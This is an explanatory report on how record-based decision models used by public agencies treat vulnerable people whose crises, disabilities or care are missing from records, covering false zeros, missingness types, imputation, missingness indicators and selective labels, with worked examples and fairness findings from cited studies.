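# How decision models treat vulnerable people who are missing from their records

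## How vulnerable people go missing from records

A record-based decision system is software that scores people, ranks them or gives advice about them using information that organisations already hold, such as benefit claims, hospital visits or reports to child protection services. Public bodies use these systems to help decide whom to investigate, audit, house or treat first. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) lists criminal justice, child welfare, welfare fraud detection, tax audits, homelessness services and health care among the fields that have adopted them.

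Decision models give a new case a high risk score if past cases with the same pattern of entries ended badly. Disability, crisis and need affect how cases end, but they are often missing from the records, often because of the condition itself. For example, if someone is too unwell to phone a service, the service has no call to record.

Gaps can enter a decision model through its training data, input data or labels. Training data are the past cases from which developers build the model. Input data describe the new person being assessed. Labels are the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a model for judging whether a child's return from care to the family will succeed. Its inputs include the child's age, the number of earlier reports naming the child as a victim, and whether the latest report came from a mandatory reporter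 (a professional whom the law obliges to report suspected abuse). The label is whether the return succeeded. Most of these inputs depend on somebody having made a report, so a child whose teacher never reported suspected abuse looks the same to the model as a child with nothing to report. Better training data would not help that child, because the child's own file would still lack the report. Labels also have gaps when nobody recorded the harm.

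### How the gaps arise

Some people never contact the service. Appleby, Kapur and colleagues (2026), in the *Annual Report 2026* of the UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health, counted 71,519 suicides in the UK and Jersey between 2013 and 2023. Of those who died, 26% had been in contact with mental health services in the previous 12 months. Among people aged 75 and over, 20% had. A model that used the past year's mental health records would have had no records for about three-quarters of the people who died.

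That proportion depends heavily on what counts as contact. The inquiry has not yet collected data on people whose only contact was a one-off psychiatric assessment in an emergency department, but it plans to. Healthcare Management's *People referred to mental health services account for 60% of suicides* uses a much wider count, covering everyone with a referral to mental health services. Around 80% of that group had an open referral in the year before death, but about 14% of those had no contact or hospital stay, and their files held little beyond the referral.

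Other people do reach a service, but their records are incomplete because nobody asks them for the information. *A Conference (Missingness in Action) to Address Missingness in Data and AI* (Rose, Barber and colleagues, 2023) analyses the transcript of a Stanford conference on gaps in health data. One speaker there admitted that physicians are "not very good at asking people" about their circumstances outside the clinic, and so have no data on them. This is expert testimony rather than a measurement, but *From Administrative Chaos to Analytical Cohorts* (Paz, 2025) measures a similar gap in a less sensitive setting. Of 24,133 engineering students at a Latin American public university, 43.4% had no usable record of the type of secondary school they had attended, largely because older enrolment forms did not consistently capture it. Not asking can also be a political choice. *Missing Data* (Jungs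 de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio) reports that in 2021, 11 of Brazil's 26 states did not collect, or decided not to share, the race of people killed by the police.

Fear and stigma keep people from disclosing information about themselves. Akpinar and colleagues note that some women who smoked during pregnancy deny it in health surveys, which puts a false "no" in the record and is worse than a blank. In *Disability and Assistive Technology in Population-Based Data*, Danemayer and Holloway observe that institutions have used registry data to surveil and discriminate against marginalised groups. This gives people good reason to stay off a disability register, even when they must join it to get specialised support. Adding missing people to records therefore does not always help them. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues go further and treat some missing data as protection that a community has deliberately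 created.

Sometimes a full record exists, but another body holds it. US government agencies can routinely see the medical claims of people on Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance programmes, but not those of people with private insurance. If an agency's model counts stays in a psychiatric hospital over the past year, a patient whose private insurer paid for three stays has a count of 0. That count looks the same as the count for a person who was never ill. This problem is called feature under-reporting, where an input shows zero or "no" because nothing was recorded, and nothing marks it as missing.

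A form can also lack a category for a person's condition. *Toward Disability Data Justice* (Zhuang and Goggin, 2025) recounts how Singapore first collected disability statistics in its census in 2020. The census found that 2.5% of residents had difficulty with a basic activity in one of six domains: seeing, hearing, mobility, self-care, communication and remembering. Disability organisations and academics welcomed the figure, though some asked for data on each type of disability, including intellectual and developmental ones. The census records a developmental disability only as, for example, difficulty with communication, and may miss one that causes difficulty outside these domains.

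Finally, a crisis can begin after the last update. Among patients with a primary diagnosis of anxiety disorder who died by suicide, clinicians had judged the short-term risk to be low or absent in 83% of cases. Some of those judgements may have been wrong at the time, and some patients may have deteriorated later, but the percentage doesn't separate the two. The timing of deaths after hospital discharge is stronger evidence. In 2020–2023, deaths in the first week peaked on days 4 and 6 (20 and 19 deaths), counting the day of discharge as day 1. England had recently begun to require a follow-up contact within 72 hours, and Appleby and colleagues worry that early contact postponed some deaths without preventing them. The daily numbers are small, but they fit a pattern in which the newest entry in the file is a completed follow-up and the danger comes after it. Training data also become outdated.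 The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has to compile its suicide figures from state and local databases, and U.S. Medicine notes that its reports regularly run two years behind.

### How official data count disability

Disability deserves a closer look, because official sources define it differently and each source misses different people.

Health records include a disability only if it has been diagnosed. Where diagnostic services are sparse, or a clinic has no step-free entrance, fewer people get a diagnosis and disability looks rarer than it is. Registers include only people who have come forward. Doing so can be prohibitively difficult, and people must first regard their own need as significant. Danemayer and Holloway expect both obstacles to make register-based estimates too low, especially for mild impairments and where stigma is widespread. Zhuang and Goggin stress that much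 disability data comes from administrative records rather than censuses, and that governments can change the criteria for disability benefits. A person can therefore drop out of the disability data with no change in health.

Surveys of functioning avoid some of these problems because respondents report what they find difficult instead of which conditions they have. The best-known tool is the Short Set of the Washington Group on Disability Statistics, a United Nations body that develops comparable measures. Its six questions have answers ranging from no difficulty to "cannot do at all", and none of them mentions disability. This helps identify older people in particular, many of whom have lost function but don't think of themselves as disabled. By 2023, 70 of 188 countries had used the Short Set in national data collection.

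Functional questions still miss some people. Danemayer and Holloway cite work by Boggs and colleagues in which these questions produced higher estimates than clinical thresholds but did not identify everyone with a moderate or severe clinical impairment. Asking the questions first and following up with a clinical assessment worked best. Surveys can also miss people because some families hide disabled children from surveyors, deaf respondents may not have the interpreter they need, and many surveys make no provision for people living in institutions. A relative or carer often answers for people with intellectual disabilities, which is a weak substitute when the question is about how hard something feels.

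### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by its cause. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly assumed until the mid-1970s that values went missing totally at random. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when analysts can legitimately ignore the process that causes the gaps, and the modern classification grew out of his answer. In the notation below, R is the pattern of present and missing values, Y_obs denotes the recorded values, and Y_mis denotes the missing ones.

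- Missing completely at random: whether a value is recorded has nothing to do with any value, recorded or not, so P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R). A scanner that destroys every fiftieth form regardless of its contents produces gaps like this.
- Missing at random: whether a value is recorded depends only on things that are recorded, so P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R | Y_obs). If older enrolment forms lacked a question and the file holds each student's year of entry, the year may account for the gap.
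- Missing not at random: whether a value is recorded depends on the missing value itself or on something else unrecorded. People in crisis who skip the question about crisis are the obvious case.

The names are easy to misread, since data "missing at random" can be missing in a highly patterned way, and researchers have used them inconsistently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that the term "missing completely at random" does not appear in Rubin's paper, and that later authors disagreed over whether "missing at random" describes only the gaps that occurred or every pattern of gaps that could have occurred.

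An agency can estimate the values missing from its records from the recorded ones if the gaps are missing at random, but it cannot tell from the records alone whether they are. Suppose 500 applicants are identical in every recorded respect. When asked whether they are in crisis, 30 answer yes, 270 answer no and 200 leave the question blank. If the blanks are missing at random, 10% of those 200 people, or 20, should be in crisis, which brings the total to 50. But suppose instead that 100 applicants are in crisis and 70 of them could not face the question, while 130 of the other 400 skipped it for other reasons. The records would be exactly the same, so no statistical test on them can show whether 50 people are in crisis or 100.

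In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that this holds in general. Any model of incomplete data splits into two factors, one describing the recorded values together with the pattern of gaps, and one describing the missing values given both. Analysts can check only the first factor against the data. They can therefore take any model in which values are missing not at random, keep the first factor, and replace the second with one in which values are missing at random. The new model fits the recorded data exactly as well but predicts different missing values.

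A survey in Slovenia shows how much an estimate can depend on what is assumed about missing answers. A month before the country's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, the government asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Staying at home would count as a no. Many answered "don't know". If all of these answers were counted as noes, 69.4% of respondents would count as voting yes; if all were counted as yeses, 90.4% would. Nine statistical models gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. The highest estimate came from assuming that the answers were missing at random, and the actual result was 88.5%.

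Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for starting from that assumption. It is fair evidence for this survey, but it was available only because the whole country voted. A benefits office seldom sees the true answers of people who left its form blank. There is also less reason to expect the assumption to hold when the condition in question itself stops people from answering.

Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, work out what "missing at random" requires of the processes that produce gaps in data. They want researchers to justify those processes on substantive grounds instead of just invoking the term. In their scheme, under fairly general conditions, the assumption fails if a causal or statistical path still connects a variable to whether it was recorded after the analysis accounts for the other variables. A crisis that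 leaves someone too unwell to fill in a form creates such a path. Adding more variables can also hurt the analysis. For a Stockholm study of changes in sexual identity, they concluded that income should be left out because including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

### When a gap looks like a zero

All of this assumes that the analyst can see where the gaps are, which is impossible with feature under-reporting. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 200 have had five crisis contacts each and 800 have had none. If the agency's file holds the contacts of only half of the 200, the other 100 look the same as the people who had none.

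| | Five contacts in reality | None in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| File shows five contacts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| File shows zero contacts | 100 | 800 | 900 |

The file shows 900 people with zero contacts, and 100 of them, or 11%, are hidden cases. Having no recorded contacts lowers the chance that a person has been in crisis from 20% to 11%, which is still far from zero.

Adding more records of the same kind does not change the share of recorded zeros that are false. With a million people instead of a thousand, the file would contain 900,000 zeros, of which 100,000 would be false, still 11%. The agency could estimate very precisely how often a recorded zero goes with a bad outcome, but it would be no better at telling which zeros are false. A different kind of record could lower the share. If private insurers' claims revealed half of the hidden cases among the original thousand people,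 50 would remain among 850 zeros, or about 6%.

The rate of one-half keeps the arithmetic easy, and real rates vary by service and group. Akpinar and colleagues class under-reporting in administrative data as missing not at random, because whether a person's care is recorded depends on how much they rely on public services, which often correlates with characteristics that developers leave out of the model.

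### When the people on file are at higher risk

Heavy users of public services leave fuller records than people who can pay for private help, so the people missing from a file are not always the ones in most danger. Fuller records can also lead to too much official attention. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to screen reports of child maltreatment, unfairly singles out poor families for scrutiny because it draws on data about families who use public resources. A wealthier family with the same troubles that sees a private therapist has fewer of those troubles on file.

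Most US veterans who die by suicide are missing from the VA's recent health care records, but the suicide rate appears to be higher among veterans in VA care. *VA Releases Newest Veteran Suicide Data* (2026) reports that 6,398 veterans died by suicide in 2023, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, and that roughly 61% of them had not received VA health care in the last year of their lives. The rate implies a population of about 18 million veterans, of whom the VA treats roughly 6 million a year. About a third of veterans therefore accounted for 39% of the deaths. That is roughly 40 deaths per 100,000 among those in VA care and a little over 30 among the rest, before any adjustment for age or illness. Part of the difference probably arises because people who are already ill are more likely to seek care.

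## How models read missing inputs

A gap in someone's record reaches a decision model either as a false value, such as a zero, or as a blank. The model uses a false value as if it were true. If the gap is a blank, developers must choose whether to leave the person out of the training data, fill in an estimate, or let the model use the blank itself as information.

### Zeros that hide a gap

Akpinar and colleagues describe false zeros as X = Z × R. Z is the true value, such as the number of crisis contacts a person had last year. R is 1 if those contacts reached the agency's file and 0 if they did not, and X is the number in the file. The chance that R equals 1 is the reporting rate, which can differ between groups, such as people with public and private insurance. The agency has X but not R. In the basic version of the model, the outcome is a linear function of the true values, with no noise,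 so complete data would give perfect predictions and every error comes from underreporting.

Under-reporting distorts the weights that a model learns for its inputs during training. It also leaves gaps in the records of the new people to whom the model applies those weights, so correcting the weights alone is not enough to correct the predictions.

Take the thousand people from the earlier example, of whom 200 had five crisis contacts each and 800 had none, with only half of the 200 on file. Suppose the model has to predict a need score that equals the true number of contacts. The correct slope is then 1, meaning that each extra contact adds 1 to the prediction. If gaps are unrelated to the true values, an ordinary least-squares regression on the file gives this slope instead:

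true slope × Var(Z) / (E[Z²] − m × E[Z]²)

Here m is the reporting rate and Z is the true value, which has an average E[Z] of 1, an average square E[Z²] of 5 and a variance Var(Z) of 4. The slope is therefore 4 / (5 − 0.5), or 0.89.

The regression's starting point also moves, from 0 to 0.56. A person with five recorded contacts still gets the correct prediction, 0.56 + 0.89 × 5 = 5. Everyone with a recorded zero gets 0.56, the average need among those 900 people. That is slightly too high for 800 of them and far too low for the 100 hidden people, whose need is 5. The smaller slope is a minor part of the problem, because even if the file held almost none of the contacts, the formula would only lower the slope to 0.8.

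Most models also have other inputs, and some of the weight lost by the under-reported input moves to complete inputs that correlate with it. Suppose the file also has a full record of rent arrears, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Arrears have a correlation of 0.6 with crisis contacts but no effect of their own on need. With complete data, the model would give arrears a weight of 0. With half of the contacts missing, the weight on contacts falls to 0.68 and the weight on arrears rises to 0.79. This helps hidden people who are behind with the rent, but it also raises the scores of people who have arrears and no crisis. It does not help people in crisis who pay their rent on time.

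### Who gets selected

Agencies usually act on the highest scores, so the outcome for a group depends on its selection rate, the share of its members whose score passes the threshold for action. Suppose that 500 of the thousand people have public insurance and 500 have private insurance, that crisis is equally common in both groups, and that the file holds 80% of the publicly insured cases but only 20% of the privately insured ones.

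| | Public insurance | Private insurance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Five contacts in reality | 100 | 100 |
| File shows five contacts | 80 | 20 |
| File shows zero contacts | 420 | 480 |

If the agency selects the 100 people with the highest scores, it takes 16% of the publicly insured group and 4% of the privately insured group. If it had complete data and chose 100 of the 200 people in crisis at random, it would take about 10% of each group.

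The group with more gaps is not always disadvantaged in this way. Akpinar and colleagues derive the general condition for when it is, assuming that inputs follow a bell curve, both groups have the same distribution of true values, and one input is under-reported. At a high threshold, if predictions vary less when the under-reported input is falsely recorded as zero, fewer people with gaps score above it and their group is selected too rarely. If predictions vary more, the group is selected too often. At a low threshold, these results are reversed.

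They also express the condition in terms of the true weights. The group with more gaps is over-selected at a high threshold only if

(1/β₁) × Σ βⱼ Cov(Z₁, Zⱼ) < −c

where β₁ is the true weight of the under-reported input, the βⱼ are the weights of the other inputs, Cov measures how each of them moves with the under-reported one, and c is a positive number that depends on the data and the reporting rate. If all the weights are positive and all the inputs rise together, the left side is positive and the group with more gaps is always under-selected. Over-selection needs inputs that offset each other strongly. Visits to a paediatrician and visits to an internist (a doctor for adults) could be a pair of this kind, because both can signal poor health but few people make many of both. Akpinar and colleagues think that data with a strong enough offset are uncommon in practice.

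Their experiments mostly fit that view. They took 2018 census data on 195,665 Californians and generated artificial incomes from a linear model, so that they knew the true relationship. They then replaced between 0% and 90% of one input's values with zeros, for one group at a time, and counted people as selected if their predicted income was high. When they hid education or weekly working hours for either women or men, the model selected too few people from that group, and the shortfall generally grew as they hid more.

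The same thing happened with the records of 7,214 people in the COMPAS dataset, which researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. When the team hid prior convictions in one group, the model flagged too few people in that group. If courts convict one group more often for the same conduct, that group has the fuller record, and a model will flag its members disproportionately often, adding to the attention they already get. Both experiments used artificial outcomes and artificial gaps, so they confirm the mechanism but don't measure how large the effect is in a working agency.

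A third experiment used real outcomes and imitated Hello Baby, a model that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, developed to find the newborns at greatest risk of being removed from their families by child protective services within three years. The data covered 39,365 births in a US county, with 51 inputs, and 28% of the families had Medicaid. Akpinar and colleagues trained one model on the original data and another after setting the behavioural-health inputs to zero for every mother without Medicaid. When the county selected up to 10% of all families, the second model picked Medicaid families about 10% more often than the first. It also picked Black families more often, because Black mothers in the data were more likely than others to have Medicaid.

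The full effect of under-reporting could be larger, because the original data probably already lacked much of the care that private insurers had paid for. Leaving out the behavioural-health inputs altogether reversed the disparity between Medicaid and other families rather than removing it, and significantly raised the selection of Black families when the county selected less than about 7% overall.

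Over-selection can hurt or help a family, depending on what a high score leads to. In the county's screening of maltreatment reports, a high score can lead to an investigation, which is the extra scrutiny that Eubanks criticised. In Hello Baby, it leads to an offer of voluntary support, so Medicaid families gain. A privately insured mother whose depression never reached the county's records loses out, because her score is too low for her to be offered that support. Her score is also too low in a maltreatment screening, which may spare her an intrusion but may also leave a child without protection.

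### Correcting for false zeros

Akpinar and colleagues adapted several standard methods for missing data by treating every zero as a possible missing value, but none worked reliably. When they replaced all zeros in the count of prior convictions with plausible estimates, the model over-selected the group with gaps, because the estimates gave convictions to many people who truly had none. When they left weekly hours out of the census data, the model over-selected women, because it could no longer account for women reporting fewer hours than men (35.4 a week, compared with 40.1).

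Training only on people with nonzero values recovered the true weights but made the disparity worse. New people's records still contained false zeros, and the model had not shifted any weight to the correlated inputs that could partly stand in for the missing values.

Akpinar and colleagues propose a correction for each of the two points where the damage occurs. The one for training changes the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction that training tries to minimise. For each record the new loss is

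(1/m) × L(recorded value) − ((1 − m)/m) × L(0)

where L(0) is the loss the model would incur if the under-reported input were zero. With a reporting rate of one-half, this is twice the ordinary loss minus L(0). For a person with five contacts, the file shows 5 half of the time, which gives 2L(5) − L(0). The other half of the time it shows 0, which gives 2L(0) − L(0), or L(0). The average of the two is L(5), the loss that complete data would have produced. Over enough people, training on this loss recovers the true slope of 1.

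The correction at prediction replaces each recorded zero with the average true value among people who have a recorded zero. An agency that knows the reporting rate can calculate this average from its file. In the example, the average recorded value is 0.5 and the reporting rate is 0.5, so the true average is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The 10% of people with five recorded contacts contribute 0.5 of that average. The remaining 0.5, spread over the 90% with recorded zeros, comes to 0.56 each. This replacement gives the smallest squared error of any single value, but it is still far from a hidden person's true value of 5.

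With one input and one reporting rate, the two corrections together leave the predictions unchanged, at 0.56 for a recorded zero and 5 for a recorded five. The corrections can change predictions when there are other inputs or when reporting rates differ between groups. In the insurance example, the best value for a recorded zero is 0.24 for people with public insurance and 0.83 for people with private insurance. The higher value moves all 480 privately insured people with recorded zeros closer to the threshold, but only other inputs can distinguish the 80 who were in crisis.

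In the COMPAS experiment, group-specific corrections considerably reduced the disparity in selection rates with no visible loss of accuracy. This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because the gaps were artificial and the relationship was truly linear. Akpinar and colleagues leave tests on real administrative data to future work. The corrections also require the agency to know each person's group when it scores them, and agencies generally have no marker of who has private cover for which services.

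A bigger obstacle is that both corrections need the reporting rate, which agencies rarely know. Outside data, such as claims from private insurers, could help by showing how many people truly had no treatment. Without such data, Akpinar and colleagues estimate the rate from the file. They train a second model to predict, from the other inputs and the outcome, whether the file will show a nonzero value. They then average its predictions over people whose file does show one. In the thousand-person example, the outcome identifies the 200 people in crisis, the file shows a nonzero value for half of them, and the estimate is correctly 50%.

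This works only if gaps fall completely at random within each group, which may well be untrue of people in crisis. Suppose that 100 of the 200 people had milder crises, of which the file holds 90%, that the other 100 had severe ones, of which it holds 10%, and that the outcomes distinguish the two kinds. The true reporting rate is still 50%. But 90 of the 100 people on file had milder crises, so the average prediction is (90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1)/100, or 82%. The agency would conclude that its file was nearly complete, although it lacked 90% of the severe cases.

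Weaker assumptions give a range that reflects the real uncertainty but may be too wide to use. *Zero Inflation as a Missing Data Problem* (2024) analyses bloodstream infections among patients who receive treatment at home through a central venous catheter. A recorded zero could mean that a patient had no infection or that an infection went unrecorded. For children receiving chemotherapy through a catheter under the skin, the bounds on the infection rate ran from 3% to 100%.

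### When the file shows a blank

When a field is visibly blank, developers can at least see where the gap is. The simplest response is to train only on complete records, but this can discard a lot of people. In *ITU-DESC*, Kavaklı and Tek (2026) built a dementia risk score using UK Biobank, a long-running health study of about 500,000 volunteers. They found that 88,961 participants had no result for APOE ε4, a gene variant that helps to predict the disease. Dropping them would have removed 18% of the cohort because of one missing input. Dropping incomplete records also doesn't settle how to handle missing inputs once the model is in use, since a benefits office still has to deal with an applicant whose form has gaps.

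Imputation fills in a missing value with an estimate made from other data. Mean imputation uses the average of the recorded values. Regression imputation predicts the value from the person's other entries. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each missing one, fits a model to each completed dataset and combines the results. Developers can also fit a separate model for every pattern of available inputs, but the number of patterns doubles with each added input, so twenty inputs give more than a million.

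A missingness indicator is an extra input that shows whether a value was recorded. In the earlier example of 500 applicants, 30 said they were in crisis, 270 said they were not, and 200 left the question blank. Suppose that 70 of those 200 were in crisis, and that half of applicants in crisis lose their home, against 10% of the rest. The true risk of losing their home among the 200 is then 24%. Imputation from the people who answered gives each of the 200 a 10% chance of being in crisis, and so a 14% risk of losing their home. A model with an indicator can learn the 24% from what happened to past applicants who left the question blank.

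Feng, Calmon and Wang explain in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* that adding an indicator for missing values to a linear model is equivalent to filling in a value estimated from the training data. In this example that value would be 0.35, the share of the 200 who were in crisis. This share can't be worked out from the form alone. It can be estimated from outcomes if the agency recorded them and if people in crisis fared equally badly whether or not they answered the question. Even then, the 24% risk is an average over 70 people whose risk is 50% and 130 whose risk is 10%.

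Feng and colleagues also prove that, for some data, a model that must have equal error rates across groups will be less accurate if it is trained after imputation than if it has access to the blanks. This holds whatever the imputation method and however large the dataset. The possible loss of accuracy grows with the amount of information the blanks carry about the outcome. The proof doesn't show that such data are typical. In experiments where they created the gaps themselves, indicators and imputation performed about equally well when values were missing completely at random or missing at random. Indicators did clearly better when values were missing not at random, which is likely when crisis or stigma causes the gaps.

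Missing values can be informative, as UK Biobank data show. Of the 38 predictors in Kavaklı and Tek's score, 37 had missing values, and all 37 were missing more often among people who later developed dementia. For 33 of them, the association remained after adjustment for age, sex, education, deprivation, ethnicity, and the year and place of assessment. Dementia developed in 1.76% of participants with no missing predictors and 3.61% of those missing three or four.

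Kavaklı and Tek nevertheless kept this information out of their model. They filled each blank with a value drawn at random from participants who had one, so that the model could not detect which values were missing. They worried that the pattern of blanks might reflect how UK Biobank ran its assessments and would not hold in a clinic. They used an older dementia model to estimate how much this choice lowers performance. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case above a random non-case, was 0.847 when it could use the blanks and 0.841 when it could not.

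That is a small loss across the whole cohort, but it probably isn't spread evenly. Participants with three or four missing values had about twice the dementia rate of those with none, and the score fills in those values with ones typical of everyone else. A method that protects the model against changes in recording can therefore make it less sensitive to the people with the most missing data.

### No method works for every group

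Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a method treats a particular group. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) predicted short-term survival for 36,296 intensive-care patients from 67 laboratory tests, and assumed that the 30% with the highest predicted risk would get priority care. They compared standard multiple imputation with a version that also used group membership to estimate the missing values. The AUCs were almost the same, 0.742 and 0.738. But adding group membership would have halved the priority care given to Black patients and doubled the gap between Black and non-Black patients in the share of high-risk patients missed, to the advantage of non-Black patients.

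Adding group membership is a common recommendation because it makes it more plausible that values are missing at random given the rest of the record. Simulations by Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that its effect depends on why the values are missing. It helped the marginalised group when the cause was poor access to care, but harmed that group when the cause was medical guidelines written around another group's symptoms.

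Indicators were no more dependable, although adding them to the intensive-care model gave the highest overall AUC, 0.786. In the simulations, they helped when doctors recorded a test only if they expected an abnormal result, but did harm when the marginalised group had less access to tests. One plausible reason is that a blank then depends more on someone's access to care than on their health. This qualifies Feng and colleagues' case for indicators. Jeanselme and colleagues found no method that consistently served marginalised groups, and recommend testing how results for each group change with the method.

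Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, report a more reassuring result, though from an unusually well-recorded setting. They filled the gaps in data on 886 children on ventilators in one intensive care unit, then created 300 versions with different kinds and amounts of missing data. They compared six ways of handling the gaps when predicting whether a child would come off the ventilator successfully. Carrying forward the last recorded value generally worked best. The amount of missing data affected performance more than the reason it was missing, even when values were missing not at random.

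Staff in that unit complete nursing assessments at least every four hours, so the last recorded value is rarely old. Carrying it forward worked best for measurements that change slowly. A benefits file may go a year without an update. If a person's crisis began last month, carrying forward the file's last entry would describe their circumstances before the crisis. Digitale and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply where records are sparser, as in primary care.

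The test data can also mislead developers about how well their method works. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, simulated 600 combinations of conditions, with 100,000 people for building each model and another 100,000 for testing it. In one set of simulations, whether a value was missing depended partly on the value itself and on the outcome. Models built on imputed data then performed worse than they should have, even if every input was complete when the models were used. Their calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, suffered most. Every method of handling missing values in the test data also gave a biased estimate of how the models would perform. Tsvetanova and colleagues advise developers who intend to allow missing values in use to build and test the model with the same imputation method it will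 use then.

### When recording habits change

An indicator is useful only as long as answers are missing for the same reasons as in the training data. If a charity starts helping applicants in crisis to complete the benefits form, the remaining blanks come from the 130 people who skipped the question for other reasons. Their risk is 10%, but the model still predicts 24%. If a fault in the online form instead deletes answers at random, the true average risk among people with blanks is 18%, because 20% of them are in crisis, but the model still predicts 24%.

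Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, measured the effect of such changes using data on 20,000 simulated people. The outcome depended on two factors, one missing for about half of them and one never recorded. The first factor was missing more often for people at low risk, as happens when doctors skip a cholesterol test for patients who seem healthy. The table shows how a model with a missingness indicator performed when recording stayed the same and when it changed.

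| Recording in use | AUC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same habits as in training | 0.699 | less than 1 percentage point |
| Everyone measured | 0.663 | about 10 points too high |
| Half measured, at random | 0.541 | about 2 points too low |
| Nobody measured | 0.500 | about 15 points too low |

While recording habits stayed the same, the indicator model outperformed a model built on complete data, which had an AUC of 0.663, because the blanks carried some information about the unrecorded factor. When the gaps became random, the indicator model lost most of its ability to rank people. Measuring everyone made its predicted risks far too high, because it had learned the risks for measured people from a group that was sicker than average. Multiple imputation had an AUC of 0.622 under the original recording habits and 0.663 when gaps were random. Groenwold stresses that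 these results come from one artificial dataset and does not recommend any method for all settings.

In this example a blank indicates low risk, whereas in UK Biobank it was associated with higher risk. Real files can contain both kinds of blank. A patient too unwell to visit a doctor is missing the same test as a healthy patient whose doctor saw no need for it. If healthy patients account for most of the blanks, the indicator lowers the unwell patient's risk score.

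A model can itself change what missing measurements mean. Once doctors know that a measurement affects the score, they may order it for different patients. Groenwold expects this more from a paper score chart, which lists its inputs, than from software that flags patients without showing why. Developers can also cause a change before the model is used. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) describes how they sometimes fill gaps in the training data with measurements that staff will not have when they use the model. It warns that the resulting distortion can cancel out everything the model gained from using the pattern of missing values.

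Models that try to avoid missing inputs can also get worse when the pattern of gaps changes. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) presents decision trees that favour inputs likely to be available for the person at hand, but these trees may find no pattern to exploit when values are missing not at random. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends testing models directly by training them under one measurement policy and evaluating them under another. Developers could run this test before release, and an agency could track the share of blanks in each input once the model is in use.

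Tracking blanks does not detect errors caused by false zeros. Suppose, as before, that claims from private insurers reveal half of the 100 hidden people in the thousand-person example. The average need among people with a recorded zero falls from 0.56 to 0.29, but the old model still predicts 0.56 for each of them. The share of blanks is zero before and after the change, so the agency would have to check predictions against outcomes to notice the error.

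## Harm that is never recorded as an outcome

Checking predictions against outcomes works only if somebody records the outcomes, and many organisations learn how a case ended only if they tested, housed or served the person. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the idea with bail decisions. A court can see whether a defendant turns up for trial only if a judge released them, so its records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved. Similarly, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports that staff chose to investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from medical testing, hiring, student placement, credit and financial audits.

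### How missing outcomes become low scores

Suppose a health service covers two groups of 1,000 people, and 10% of each group has a disease. Doctors test 800 people in the first group and 400 in the second, choosing at random within each group. They find 80 cases in the first and 40 in the second. Developers then label everyone without a positive test as healthy, so the disease rate in the training data is 8% for the first group and 4% for the second.

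A model trained on these data will rate the second group as half as risky as the first. If the service divides its next 1,200 tests in proportion to predicted risk, the groups will again get 800 and 400 tests, and doctors will again find 80 and 40 cases, so the new data will match the model's predictions. But 60 sick people in the second group will have no diagnosis, compared with 20 in the first.

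Labelling untested people as healthy is common. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, do this because their definition of a case requires certain laboratory results. Developers usually justify it by saying that a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction who get tested. In the example, training on tested people alone would have given the right rate of 10% for both groups, but only because doctors chose whom to test at random. In practice, doctors test people who look ill, and many welfare offices see only people who ask for help.

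Once a model is in use, its own threshold can determine whose outcomes are recorded. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a loop in which an organisation publishes a model, scores everyone, and observes outcomes only for people whose scores pass the threshold. If a wrongly low score keeps someone below the threshold, the organisation never observes the outcome that would correct it.

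### What developers can recover from the data

Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, use causal graphs to work out which facts about a population developers can recover from data that leaves some people out. Arrows in these graphs run from causes to effects, and one point represents the past decision that determined whether a person appears in the data. If that decision is unrelated to the outcome among people with identical records, then those in the data have the same outcome rate as those left out. Whether this holds depends on how the organisation made its decisions.

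| Basis of past decisions | Outcome rate for people with a given record | Mix of records in the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts only, as in a fully automated system | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Also unrecorded facts that affect the outcome only through recorded ones | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Also unrecorded facts that affect the outcome directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

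The last row probably describes much of welfare and health care. A caseworker may notice that an applicant is carrying everything they own, act on it, and never write it down. Giving the caseworker a computer-generated recommendation doesn't change the results in the table.

Even the first row holds only under certain conditions. If group membership affects the outcome directly, for example because landlords discriminate, the estimate has to take group membership into account. There must also be some outcomes to learn from, and there are none for people without a fixed address if a rule refused them all. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore gives an exact answer only if there is overlap, meaning that every kind of person had some chance of selection. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels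 in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even if no unrecorded facts were involved.

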